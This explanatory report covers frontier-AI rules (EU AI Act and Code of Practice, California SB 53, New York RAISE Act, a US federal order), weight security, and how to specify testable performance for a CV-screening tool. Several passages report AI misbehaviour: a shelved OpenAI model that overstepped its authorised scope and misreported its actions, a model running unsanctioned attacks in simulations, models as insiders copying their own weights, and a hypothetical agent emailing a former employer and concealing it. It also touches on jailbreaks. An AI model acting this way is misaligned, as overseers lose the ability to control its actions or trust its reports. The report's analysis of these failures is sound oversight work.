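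The date of the first sale could matter more than any of this. If the company first sells the tool to an EU employer by 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design to private employers without meeting Article 15. If the first sale is later, it has to comply from the start. The exemption may not last long, because the company will have to replace the rented model when the supplier retires it. Since the model produces the label, an authority could reasonably call the replacement a significant change to the design.

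## Extra requirements for the most capable models

The company that supplies the language model inside the recruitment tool may have duties that the tool's provider does not. The EU, California and New York have written extra rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, often called *frontier models*, and the US federal government has its own arrangement. These rules give "safe" and "secure" narrower meanings. A frontier model is safe when the risk that it will contribute to severe harm, such as a biological attack, is acceptably low. Security mostly means preventing theft of the model's weights.

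A model can therefore work exactly as designed and still be unsafe. If it gives accurate, patient laboratory advice to everyone who asks, it may be dangerous because its advice is good. Misreading two-column CVs would hardly matter under these rules, so an employer who hears that a tool runs on a model with an approved "safety framework" learns almost nothing about whether the tool sorts applications correctly.

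### Which models count

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries *systemic risk* once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The California and New York laws set their threshold at 10²⁶. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so its developer would have the EU duties but not the American ones. Most duties in both state laws also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

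Training compute is a crude proxy for how dangerous a model is. Regulators like it because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model, but better training data can make a model more capable without increasing compute.

### Acceptable risk in the EU Code

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of these models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the details in a Safety and Security chapter that providers can choose to follow. CSET called it the clearest account to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

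A company that signs must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for other risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm.

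The company must then decide how much risk it will accept. For each of the four named risks, it defines *tiers*, which are measurable levels of capability, and at least one tier must lie beyond what the model can do. A tier might resemble OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a model reaches that threshold if it can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

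The Code sets no figure for acceptable risk. A developer could estimate a 0.1% yearly chance of an attack causing €1 billion of damage, which is an expected loss of €1 million a year, and argue that this is acceptable. It would have to justify that judgement to the AI Office and add a safety margin, because tests may miss some of the model's abilities and attackers may get round safeguards. But another developer could judge the same risk unacceptable without breaking the Code.

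If the risk is not acceptable, the company must not proceed until it has reduced the risk and reassessed the model. Where necessary, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The rule covers development and internal use as well as release.

Testers must try to draw out as much of the model's ability as a relevant attacker could, which may mean giving it extra tools or further training. Under the Code, 20 business days counts as enough time for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched early and found nobody qualified. The company's report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what the model did as well as its score.

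The Code classes refusing dangerous requests as a *safety mitigation* and requires it to hold up against jailbreaks, which are user inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to refuse. Lin and colleagues' test of intent would make jailbreaks a security problem, because they involve an adversary. A developer that reads only the Code's security commitment would miss the requirement to resist them.

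### Guarding the weights

Commitment 6 of the Code covers unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. It singles out the model's weights because every other safeguard depends on keeping them secure. A company can filter requests, ban users and switch a model off only while it controls the copies, and a thief can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

Each signatory sets a *security goal* naming the attackers it intends to withstand. The goal must cover insiders and non-state outside attackers. The Code counts AI models themselves as insiders, since a model with access to its developer's systems might copy its own weights out. The goal includes state attackers only if the signatory expects them.

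Appendix 4 lists the measures. The company must keep a register of every device that holds the weights, encrypt stored copies, and decrypt them only into memory that does not persist. It must check at least every six months who and what has access. The appendix also includes background checks for staff, isolated environments for models that run code, and regular break-in attempts by the company's own testers. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must explain the replacement to the AI Office.

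One measure is to limit how fast data can leave the system that holds the model's weights. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte. An intruder could copy it in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. At a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, copying it would take nearly four months, which gives the security team a fair chance of noticing. The limit delays theft but does not rule it out, since a thief could still compress the weights or take only part of the model.

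The best-known scale for this kind of protection comes from the research organisation RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Their approximate resources | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Passwords and software updates |
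| 2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Multi-factor login, encryption, monitoring |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million | Few central copies, few people with access, hardened interfaces |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state cyber units | A hundred specialists, a year, $10 million | Isolated systems and hardware limits on outgoing data |
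| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand specialists, several years, $1 billion | Extreme physical isolation and specially secured hardware |

The Code mentions RAND's report as guidance but does not adopt its levels by name. But the Code defines a non-state attacker as a team comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. This is almost exactly RAND's level 3 attacker, so the Code's minimum is in practice close to level 3, at least against outsiders. RAND's team thought level 5 was out of reach at the time and would need years of work and help from governments.

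Developers tend to publish security targets or lists of measures, which are hard to translate into an independently confirmed security level. When Anthropic activated its "AI Safety Level 3" protections in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve access to model weights. It aimed to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, but expressly excluded well-resourced state programmes and sophisticated insiders. That sounds like RAND level 3 against outsiders and a lower level against staff. Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended RAND levels for particular capabilities, with level 2 for a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction and up to level 4 for one that can automate AI research. These recommendations are not evidence of the security level the company has achieved.

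OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, lists stricter isolation, encrypted checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning. These measures are sensible, but to compare them with RAND's scale, a buyer would need to know which attackers they have been tested against.

### When anyone can download the weights

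Commitment 6 stops applying to a model once the company makes its weights available for download, since nobody then needs to steal them. It also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one openly available model, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

This exemption is reasonable for severe harm, since an attacker will use the better model that is free. But the Code does not specify how to decide whether a closed model is "inferior" when it is worse than an open one at most tasks and better at finding software flaws. Stolen weights can also be useful for other purposes. An applicant who has the exact model inside the recruitment tool can try out thousands of hidden instructions at home and submit only the one that works. The tool's provider should therefore be just as careful even when the exemption removes the model developer's duty under the Code.

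The exemption also covers more models as open models improve. If the best open models trail the best closed ones by some months, a model that its developer must guard closely this year may be exempt from Commitment 6 next year. A developer that wants to keep its trade secrets will still guard the weights.

Supporters of open release point out that independent researchers can examine the model fully and that users do not depend on one company's terms. An employer could run an open model on its own computers, so applicants' details never leave the building. Publishing weights still leaves the separate security task of checking that a downloaded copy is the one the developer released.

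However, open release is irreversible. The Code's remedies for unacceptable risk include withdrawal and recall, but neither works on copies people have already downloaded. Users can also remove safeguards by training the model further. The Code does not ban open release, but its other commitments still apply, so the developer has to show that the risk is acceptable even without the safeguards. That should be easy for a model far below the dangerous tiers, but it is hard to see how a developer could do so for a model that could substantially help someone build a weapon, unless an equally capable open model already existed.

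### Reports, signatories and enforcement

A signatory sends the AI Office its overall safety framework and, by the time it releases a model, a report on that model. If the AI Office considers that the signatory is acting in good faith, it can send an interim report by release and the full one up to 15 business days later. Signatories update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They have to publish summaries of the framework and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive details.

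The deadlines for reporting serious incidents run from when a company learns that its model was involved. It has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day deadline covers theft of the model's weights, even if nobody has misused them yet.

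The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not listed. The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so most signatories are too small to be affected by it. A company that has not signed must still comply with Article 55 and find its own way to prove that it does.

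The legal duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

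The Commission soon had more to ask about, because models had entered real companies' systems during tests. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of one such case from a company's blog post. In September, a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of recalling models, which *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes as a first in connection with specific incidents. By 24 November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission has the power to act, but it is too early to tell what level of risk it will refuse to accept.

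### State laws and the federal arrangement

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies more on public disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control.

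The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated a version without that ban, much closer to California's law. New York's law still differs mainly in having a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

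| | EU Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | US federal arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Summaries, where necessary | Framework, and a report with each new model | Much as in California | No known duty |
| Test | Evaluations to a state-of-the-art standard, usually with outsiders | Whatever the developer's framework provides for | Much as in California | Cyber capabilities, on a classified benchmark |
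| Secure | Weights, against at least non-state attackers and insiders | Unreleased weights, as the framework describes | Much as in California | No published requirement |
| Report | Models and serious incidents to the AI Office, with incidents due in 2 to 15 days | Incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Incidents in 72 hours | Early access to models for the government |
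| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding and enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In use, officially voluntary, text unpublished |

A company that has signed the Code must report the theft of its best model's weights to EU regulators within five days. In California, such a theft is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury.

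Companies have started to write one document for several regimes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers both the Californian law and the EU Code. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines systemic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage from one incident. This is very close to California's definition, but the EU's has no such numbers and includes damage to fundamental rights. OpenAI's document also explains that the company's older Preparedness Framework remains in use and may define catastrophic risk differently, so an assessor has to check which of the two frameworks a safety claim refers to.

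The federal arrangement began with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order tells national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and design a process through which developers may submit unreleased models. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the legal publication Lawfare says the government gets access to models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, and Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority.

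Within weeks, the government was influencing releases anyway. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a chaotic ban on foreigners using the new Claude Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models and, according to Lawfare, restored them on 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to administration pressure and adds that OpenAI did not want such a process to become the long-term default. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concludes that the order really created an involuntary system of preapproval.

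The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Developers can hardly design models to meet a standard they cannot read, and outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it consistently.

### How OpenAI shelved a model

OpenAI's decisions about two models in 2026 show how a company applies these thresholds. In August, after testing a model called Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that it had "critical" cyber capabilities. The company expanded safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Seetharaman reported on 1 September that the model needed extra layers of protection during development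 as well as at release.

OpenAI nevertheless released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra, its first model with the "critical" designation. Selected organisations got it first, and the strongest cyber capabilities remained limited to a small group of trusted testers. Crossing the "critical" threshold required stronger safeguards but did not prohibit release, so the decision depended on whether OpenAI believed the safeguards were good enough.

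The next model failed for a different reason. GPT-6.1 Astra was due to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in October, according to Reuters in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, who leads the company's safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, describes one as testing whether the model stayed within its authorised scope and the other as testing how it reported its actions.

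Those weaknesses make each other worse. Suppose, for illustration, that a model oversteps its instructions in 1% of tasks and hides this in 10% of those cases. Its supervisors will miss one violation in every 1,000 tasks. If both rates double, the supervisors will miss four. In the recruitment tool, a model with access to email might write to an applicant's former employer to check a certificate, then report only that it had labelled the CV, perhaps correctly.

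These were tests of *alignment*, which means whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The decision therefore returns to the ordinary meaning of safety, which is performing as intended. Capability thresholds largely leave this out, so a model can stay below every threshold for weapons and hacking and still be too untrustworthy to handle someone's email.

However, the bar was partly relative to the model's released predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which had problems of its own. Doing worse than a predecessor is worrying only in proportion to how good the predecessor was. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites a report that the UK's AI Security Institute published on the same day as the decision. The report found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI planned to keep using GPT-6.1's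 base model while it worked on the failings. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026) recorded the release of a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Who should set the thresholds

All of these regimes except the federal one let developers write most of their own thresholds. Part of the case for this is practical, since developers have the models, the test results and most of the specialists, and can revise a threshold in weeks when a law might take years. OpenAI has argued for "industry-led standards" and says it will work on them with other laboratories with or without government support. The GPT-6.1 decision is decent evidence that a company will sometimes accept a commercial loss because of its own tests. OpenAI gave up the launch the day before its DevDay event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

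Jackson credits OpenAI for that but thinks the decision should not have been OpenAI's. A company gains from having the best model on the market, and one company's restraint gives its rivals a chance to get ahead. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) make a related criticism of the EU's system. They argue that broad discretion for providers, together with industry's part in writing standards, could weaken the limits on AI agents, which are systems that act with little supervision.

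A company can also change its thresholds when they become inconvenient. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August 2026 because they were out of date. OpenAI was tightening its controls and had paused its largest planned training run of one kind, but a company under more financial pressure could use the same freedom to loosen its controls. California's law also gives cautious developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because it penalises developers that break their own published frameworks, and a vague framework is hard to break.

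The federal arrangement took some decisions away from developers, but it replaced thresholds that outsiders could at least read with a classified benchmark and an unpublished framework, so government thresholds are not automatically better. Outside reviewers such as METR, which examined Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, can challenge a company's or a government's reasoning only if they can see it.

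The disagreement is therefore more about whether anyone else can reject a threshold than about who drafts it. California's attorney general can punish a company for breaking its framework, but the law sets no minimum level of safety for the framework. The EU's rules are stronger on paper because the AI Office sees a developer's justification with most redactions removed, can test the model itself and can order changes. Developers will not know how strict the AI Office is until it rejects a threshold that one of them has proposed.

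## Stating the intended performance so that it can be tested

The provider of the recruitment tool also has to set thresholds, though for wrong labels rather than weapons. Nobody can test whether the tool performs as intended until someone writes down its task, its users, its operating conditions, the errors to tolerate and what must happen when it fails. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the AI Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, and takes that purpose from the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. If these describe the purpose only as "smarter hiring", no test can show that the tool has failed to achieve it.

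Providers also have to set performance targets before testing. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, they must test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A provider that runs its tests first and adopts the score as its target cannot fail, so passing is meaningless, even if the score is informative.

Makers of conventional software start from a functional specification. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) explains that this is harder for a trained system because its surroundings are usually too varied to put into rules. The paper proposes that engineers instead describe the situations the system may meet and assign them probabilities, so that testers can draw cases from the result. For the recruitment tool, engineers would list layouts, file types and career patterns,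 and estimate how often each occurs.

### Task, users and operating conditions

"Sort job applications" is too loose a task to test, because testers can count errors only where there is a right answer. The specification needs rules for cases such as whether four years of half-time bookkeeping meet a two-year requirement, or whether an expired payroll certificate counts. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns the Act's requirements into 488 questions for makers of recruitment tools, including how the provider chose the correct labels for its test CVs and who assigned them. A provider could have two recruiters label each CV separately under the written rules and a third settle disagreements.

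The task description must also match the advertising. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would have providers describe limits on use clearly and consistently in all their materials. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. A company whose terms forbid using its chatbot for hiring decisions, but whose advertisements show it screening CVs, would therefore probably be the provider of a high-risk system. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, but a company would be unwise to rely on its terms of service to exclude uses it advertises.

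Article 9 requires providers to consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect of the deployer. A recruiter who knows that the label covers only the stated requirements will use it differently from an office manager who takes "does not" to mean "unsuitable". The specification should state which of these users the provider expects.

Engineers who work on self-driving cars call a system's written operating conditions its *operational design domain*. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives an example from industry, a model that checks photographs for faulty welds. Experts set limits on the brightness of the image and allowed the part to be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and to be up to 5 millimetres out of place. A tester can check each of these limits. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that most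 assessments of algorithms look at a system's general properties and ignore such limits. A buyer makes the same mistake by relying on a language model's score in a general reading test, which doesn't cover CVs from applicants in Lyon.

For CVs, the conditions would include language, file type, layout and kind of job. A provider could make its test easier by allowing only single-column Word files, but applicants choose their own layouts, so the employer would have to read most CVs by hand. The provider also could not make the employer responsible for the layouts, because the European Commission's *Article 26* page makes deployers responsible for the relevance of input data only to the extent that they control it.

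### Robustness of what, and to what

A promise that the tool is "robust" also has to be stated so that it can be tested. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) separates two questions: which aspect of performance has to stay stable ("robustness of what"), and under which disturbances ("robustness to what"). For the recruitment tool, the promise could be that the accuracy of the label stays stable when the CV's layout changes. A promise that recall stays stable when the CV contains spelling mistakes would need a different test, and the tool might well pass one and fail the other.

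Tamponi and colleagues argue that the use case, the data and the model together determine which disturbances matter. The use case covers the field, the task and the surroundings in which people use the system. The type of data matters because photographs are subject to blur and noise, while text varies by character, word or sentence. Models are also sensitive to different disturbances. Batch normalisation, a common step in training image classifiers, can raise accuracy while making some models easier to attack. In the recruitment tool, the text extraction is sensitive to columns, and the language model may be sensitive to whether the certificates come before or after the work history.

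Their best evidence is a comparison of two published studies. Both used the same broad type of neural network to detect disease in medical images, and both measured how well it separated sick from healthy cases before and after a disturbance. The disturbances differed, so neither test could replace the other. The kidney cancer study attacked its model with six methods of altering images. The tuberculosis study trained its model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones, to see how well it worked on a different population.

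They conclude from this that Europe needs sector-specific standards as well as general ones. The general standards would fix principles and vocabulary. Each sector's standards would list the disturbances to expect, their causes and possible remedies. The standards bodies would also keep a public repository of tests and benchmarks, and providers could propose additions to it.

Tamponi and colleagues report that the Commission's own Joint Research Centre wants a small number of requirements that apply across sectors, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary, because general standards are quicker to develop and easier to maintain. The centre also expects general standards to be clear and prescriptive enough for providers to choose suitable tests, which Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible. They point out that the Commission's formal request to the standards bodies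 allows for specifications by sector and use case, and asks for at least a range of technical options.

The medical comparison doesn't fully support either side. It shows that one general test is not enough, but the two studies come from the same sector, so a standard for medical imaging would still leave much of the choice to the provider. A general standard that required every provider to answer the two questions in writing might achieve more than its critics expect.

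For now, the drafters seem to be keeping the standards general. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the planned European standard on accuracy as "not specific to any particular sector". DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the German standards institute's project on that standard, and DIN lists the same date for the companion standard on robustness. A provider preparing for December 2027 should not wait for either standard for guidance on two-column CVs.

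### Choosing the metric

The tolerated errors depend on how the provider counts them. Each applicant the recruitment tool labels falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a qualified applicant who gets the favourable label, and a false positive (FP) is an unqualified applicant who gets it. A true negative (TN) is an unqualified applicant whom the tool rejects, and a false negative (FN) is a qualified applicant whom it rejects.

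| Metric | Formula | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) | One figure that an employer can easily compare with its own results |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Shows how much of the recruiter's reading is worthwhile |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Shows how many qualified applicants reach the recruiter |
| False negative rate in group *g* | FN*g* / (TP*g* + FN*g*) | Shows whose qualified applicants the tool loses |

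Suppose 1,000 of an employer's 5,000 applicants are qualified. One version of the tool rejects 300 of them and lets through 200 unqualified people. Another rejects only 50 qualified people but lets through 450 unqualified ones. Both make 500 errors, so both are 90% accurate. The first has 70% recall and 78% precision, and the second has 95% recall and 68% precision.

The choice between precision and recall depends on how much harm each error does. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a filter that selects harmless videos for children. Precision should come first there, because losing some harmless videos is better than showing a harmful one. A shop looking for thieves may prefer recall and accept false alarms. With the recruitment tool, the recruiter can catch a false positive but never sees a false negative, so recall should have more weight than it does in the accuracy measure.

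Group figures can mislead in the same way. Suppose a system assesses two groups of 1,000 applicants, each with 200 qualified people, and makes 100 errors in each group. In the first group, 80 of the errors are wrongful rejections, and in the second, 20 are. Accuracy is 90% in both groups, but the false negative rate is 40% in the first and 10% in the second. An assessor who sees only accuracy by group would miss this difference.

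When the share of qualified people differs between groups, a tool usually cannot score equally on every metric in every group. If *p* is the share of a group that is qualified, *r* the recall and *f* the share of unqualified people whom the tool lets through, then precision is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). With a recall of 90% and *f* at 10%, precision is 90% in a group where half are qualified and 69% in a group where a fifth are. The provider has to decide which metrics should be equal across groups and explain why. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use must report performance for particular groups "when appropriate", which leaves the provider some room to decide which groups those are.

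### Foreseeable misuse and fallback

The Act defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers must evaluate the risks of such misuse and describe them in the instructions. For example, an employer might run the tool on Polish CVs because a few came in, or enter "under 35" as a requirement. Neither misuse requires hostile intent, and hostile use needs a separate analysis.

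A warning in the manual is the weakest response to a risk. Article 9 requires providers to remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then to control what remains, and to provide information and, where appropriate, training. The tool can detect that a CV is in Polish and leave it unlabelled, and it can reject an age limit entered by the employer. It can't easily detect that a recruiter has started looking only at the label, so that risk calls for training.

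The Act's preamble, on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75* page, gives the example of a system that safely interrupts its operation when it meets certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries. Whether stopping is safe depends on what the system does. It may be safe for a driverless train, but a recruitment tool that stops on the closing date may prevent people from applying. Punzi and colleagues also ask providers about failures in the systems they depend on, such as an outage at the model's supplier or an update that changes the model's behaviour. The specification should name a fallback for each of these cases and set a deadline for it. For example, referring an application to a recruiter doesn't help the applicant if the referral arrives after the interviews.

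Fallbacks can also inflate the accuracy figure. If the tool refers the hardest 1,000 of 5,000 CVs to a person and gets 90% of the rest right, the provider can advertise 90% accuracy even though the employer still has to review a fifth of the CVs. The provider should therefore report the share of CVs the tool refers, broken down by group.

### Why open-ended text and agents are harder to specify

The recruitment tool has two possible outputs, and one of them is right. If the provider added a paragraph explaining each decision to the applicant, thousands of different paragraphs would be acceptable, and many others would be fluent and polite but wrong. The tool may also produce a different paragraph each time it processes the same CV.

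*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) examined a financial advice chatbot that looked up documents before answering. The company rebuilt the document collection every week. Over six weeks, the rate of fabricated answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, although the model's weights had not changed. A specification that covered only the model would have missed this, so the specification also has to cover the documents, the settings and the written instructions given to the model.

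To look for bias in free text, Paul and Nandy replaced the vague idea of "framing" with eight features that a program can measure, such as reading level, hedging and the number of direct recommendations. They sent the chatbot 500 queries that differed only in the customer's implied demographics. Three of the eight features varied with the customer, most clearly the balance between caution and opportunity and the strength of the recommendations. This method makes bias easier to test for but, as they acknowledge, misses any bias that the eight features don't capture. For example, a chatbot could use the same tone with every customer while giving one group worse advice.

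Intended performance is even harder to state in a testable form for agents, because each action changes the situation in which they choose the next. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) contrasts driving, where engineers can list the weather, road types and speeds in advance, with military settings, where an opponent tries to create conditions outside any such list. The paper suggests that developers still declare a space of situations, sample it systematically, and claim coverage only of that space. This keeps the claim accurate but doesn't reduce how often the agent meets situations the developer didn't declare.

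An agent's specification also needs to state what the agent is authorised to do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that an agent should recognise when a request or situation lies outside its assessed domain, and then halt, refuse or escalate as specified. Where several agents work together, the domain includes the messages, tasks and credentials they pass to one another. Paul and Nandy sort actions by their consequences. An agent must wait for approval before doing anything irreversible, but it can take actions that someone can undo and have them reviewed afterwards. If the recruitment tool could send email, it would clearly need approval before writing to an applicant's current employer.

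### When the specification is the problem

An employer sets up a CV-screening tool with the requirement "no gap in employment longer than three months". The tool reads every CV correctly and rejects everyone with a longer gap, including people who were ill or took parental leave. It is 100% accurate and performs exactly as intended, so the harm comes from the employer's requirement.

A specification can also be incomplete. Suppose the rules don't cover foreign payroll certificates. The recruiters who prepare the test can't agree on how to label CVs with these certificates, so they leave them out. The tool will still label such CVs once it is in use, but its excellent test score won't measure how well it does so.

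This is the main weakness of defining safety as performing as intended, so it matters who decides what is intended. Under the Act, the provider does. There is a practical reason for this, since the provider designs the system and an authority can hold it to its own documents. But the employer also sets much of the purpose by typing in the requirements, and the applicants, who bear the consequences, have no say in it. Even Punzi and colleagues, who took applicants' rights seriously, designed their toolkit with a bank's developers and compliance staff.

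The law partly makes up for this by protecting certain interests whatever the specification contains. Article 9 requires the provider to look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that arise even when everyone uses the system as intended, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool, and must suspend it if it has reason to think that following the instructions creates such a risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 82* page, a national authority must require corrective measures if a system complies with the Act but still endangers these interests. The provider of the tool that rejects applicants with career gaps therefore could not defend itself by pointing to the tool's accuracy.

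These protections have limits. The provider is the first to judge what risk is acceptable, and Article 9 covers only risks that design, development or better information can reasonably reduce. Article 82 depends on an authority noticing the problem, probably after the tool has rejected many people. Some bad requirements infringe nobody's rights. An employer that demands a university degree for routine bookkeeping may turn away good candidates without breaking the law, and nothing in the tool's specification will prevent this.

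### A specification for the recruitment tool

| Element | What the provider specifies |
|---|---|
| Task | Label each application "meets the stated requirements" or "does not", under written rules for doubtful cases |
| Users | Recruiters with training in what the label means |
| Conditions | English-language CVs for office jobs, as PDF or Word files, in a published range of layouts |
| Tolerated errors | Accuracy of at least 90% overall and in every applicant group, and a loss of at most 2 percentage points when the same CV is reformatted |
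| Misuse | Decline CVs in other languages, and refuse requirements such as an age limit |
| Response to failure | Refer the application to a person when the tool cannot read the file |

The 90% target is a judgement, because the Act does not set a figure. A 90% target allows 500 wrong labels in 5,000, which is a lot. But if a fifth of the applicants were qualified, a system that rejected everybody would score only 80%, so a system has to distinguish between applicants to reach 90%. A target can also be too high. If two careful recruiters agree on only 95% of the test CVs, a 99% target would measure agreement with one particular recruiter.

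Requiring 90% accuracy in every group stops good results for a large group from hiding bad ones for a small group. Overall accuracy is the average of the group figures, weighted by size, so if the groups cover everyone, the overall target adds nothing. The overall target matters when some applicants belong to no measured group or decline to state one. Accuracy estimates for small groups are uncertain, which is a problem for the statistical test.

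Applicants have the best grounds to contest the 90% accuracy threshold. If only 5% of applicants for a vacancy are qualified, a tool that rejects everyone is 95% accurate and passes. Applicants could reasonably also demand a minimum recall (the share of qualified applicants the tool accepts) in each group, and the provider should at least publish recall alongside accuracy. But the instructions for use go to the employer, so applicants may never see the 90% figure.

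The reformatting limit is needed because a layout that only one CV in a thousand uses can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 points, even if the system gets every such CV wrong. A reformatted CV contains the same facts, so ideally accuracy would not fall at all. A two-point limit leaves room for occasional extraction errors and allows up to 100 extra wrong labels if all 5,000 applicants use the new layout. The provider should apply the limit to each layout separately, because a 20-point loss in one layout and none in nine others averages two points, which would meet the limit.

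An assessor could object that a tool with 90% accuracy on the original CVs may drop to 88% on the reformatted ones. Paul and Nandy's formula for setting a threshold would prevent this:

τ = max(τ_floor, τ_baseline − δ)

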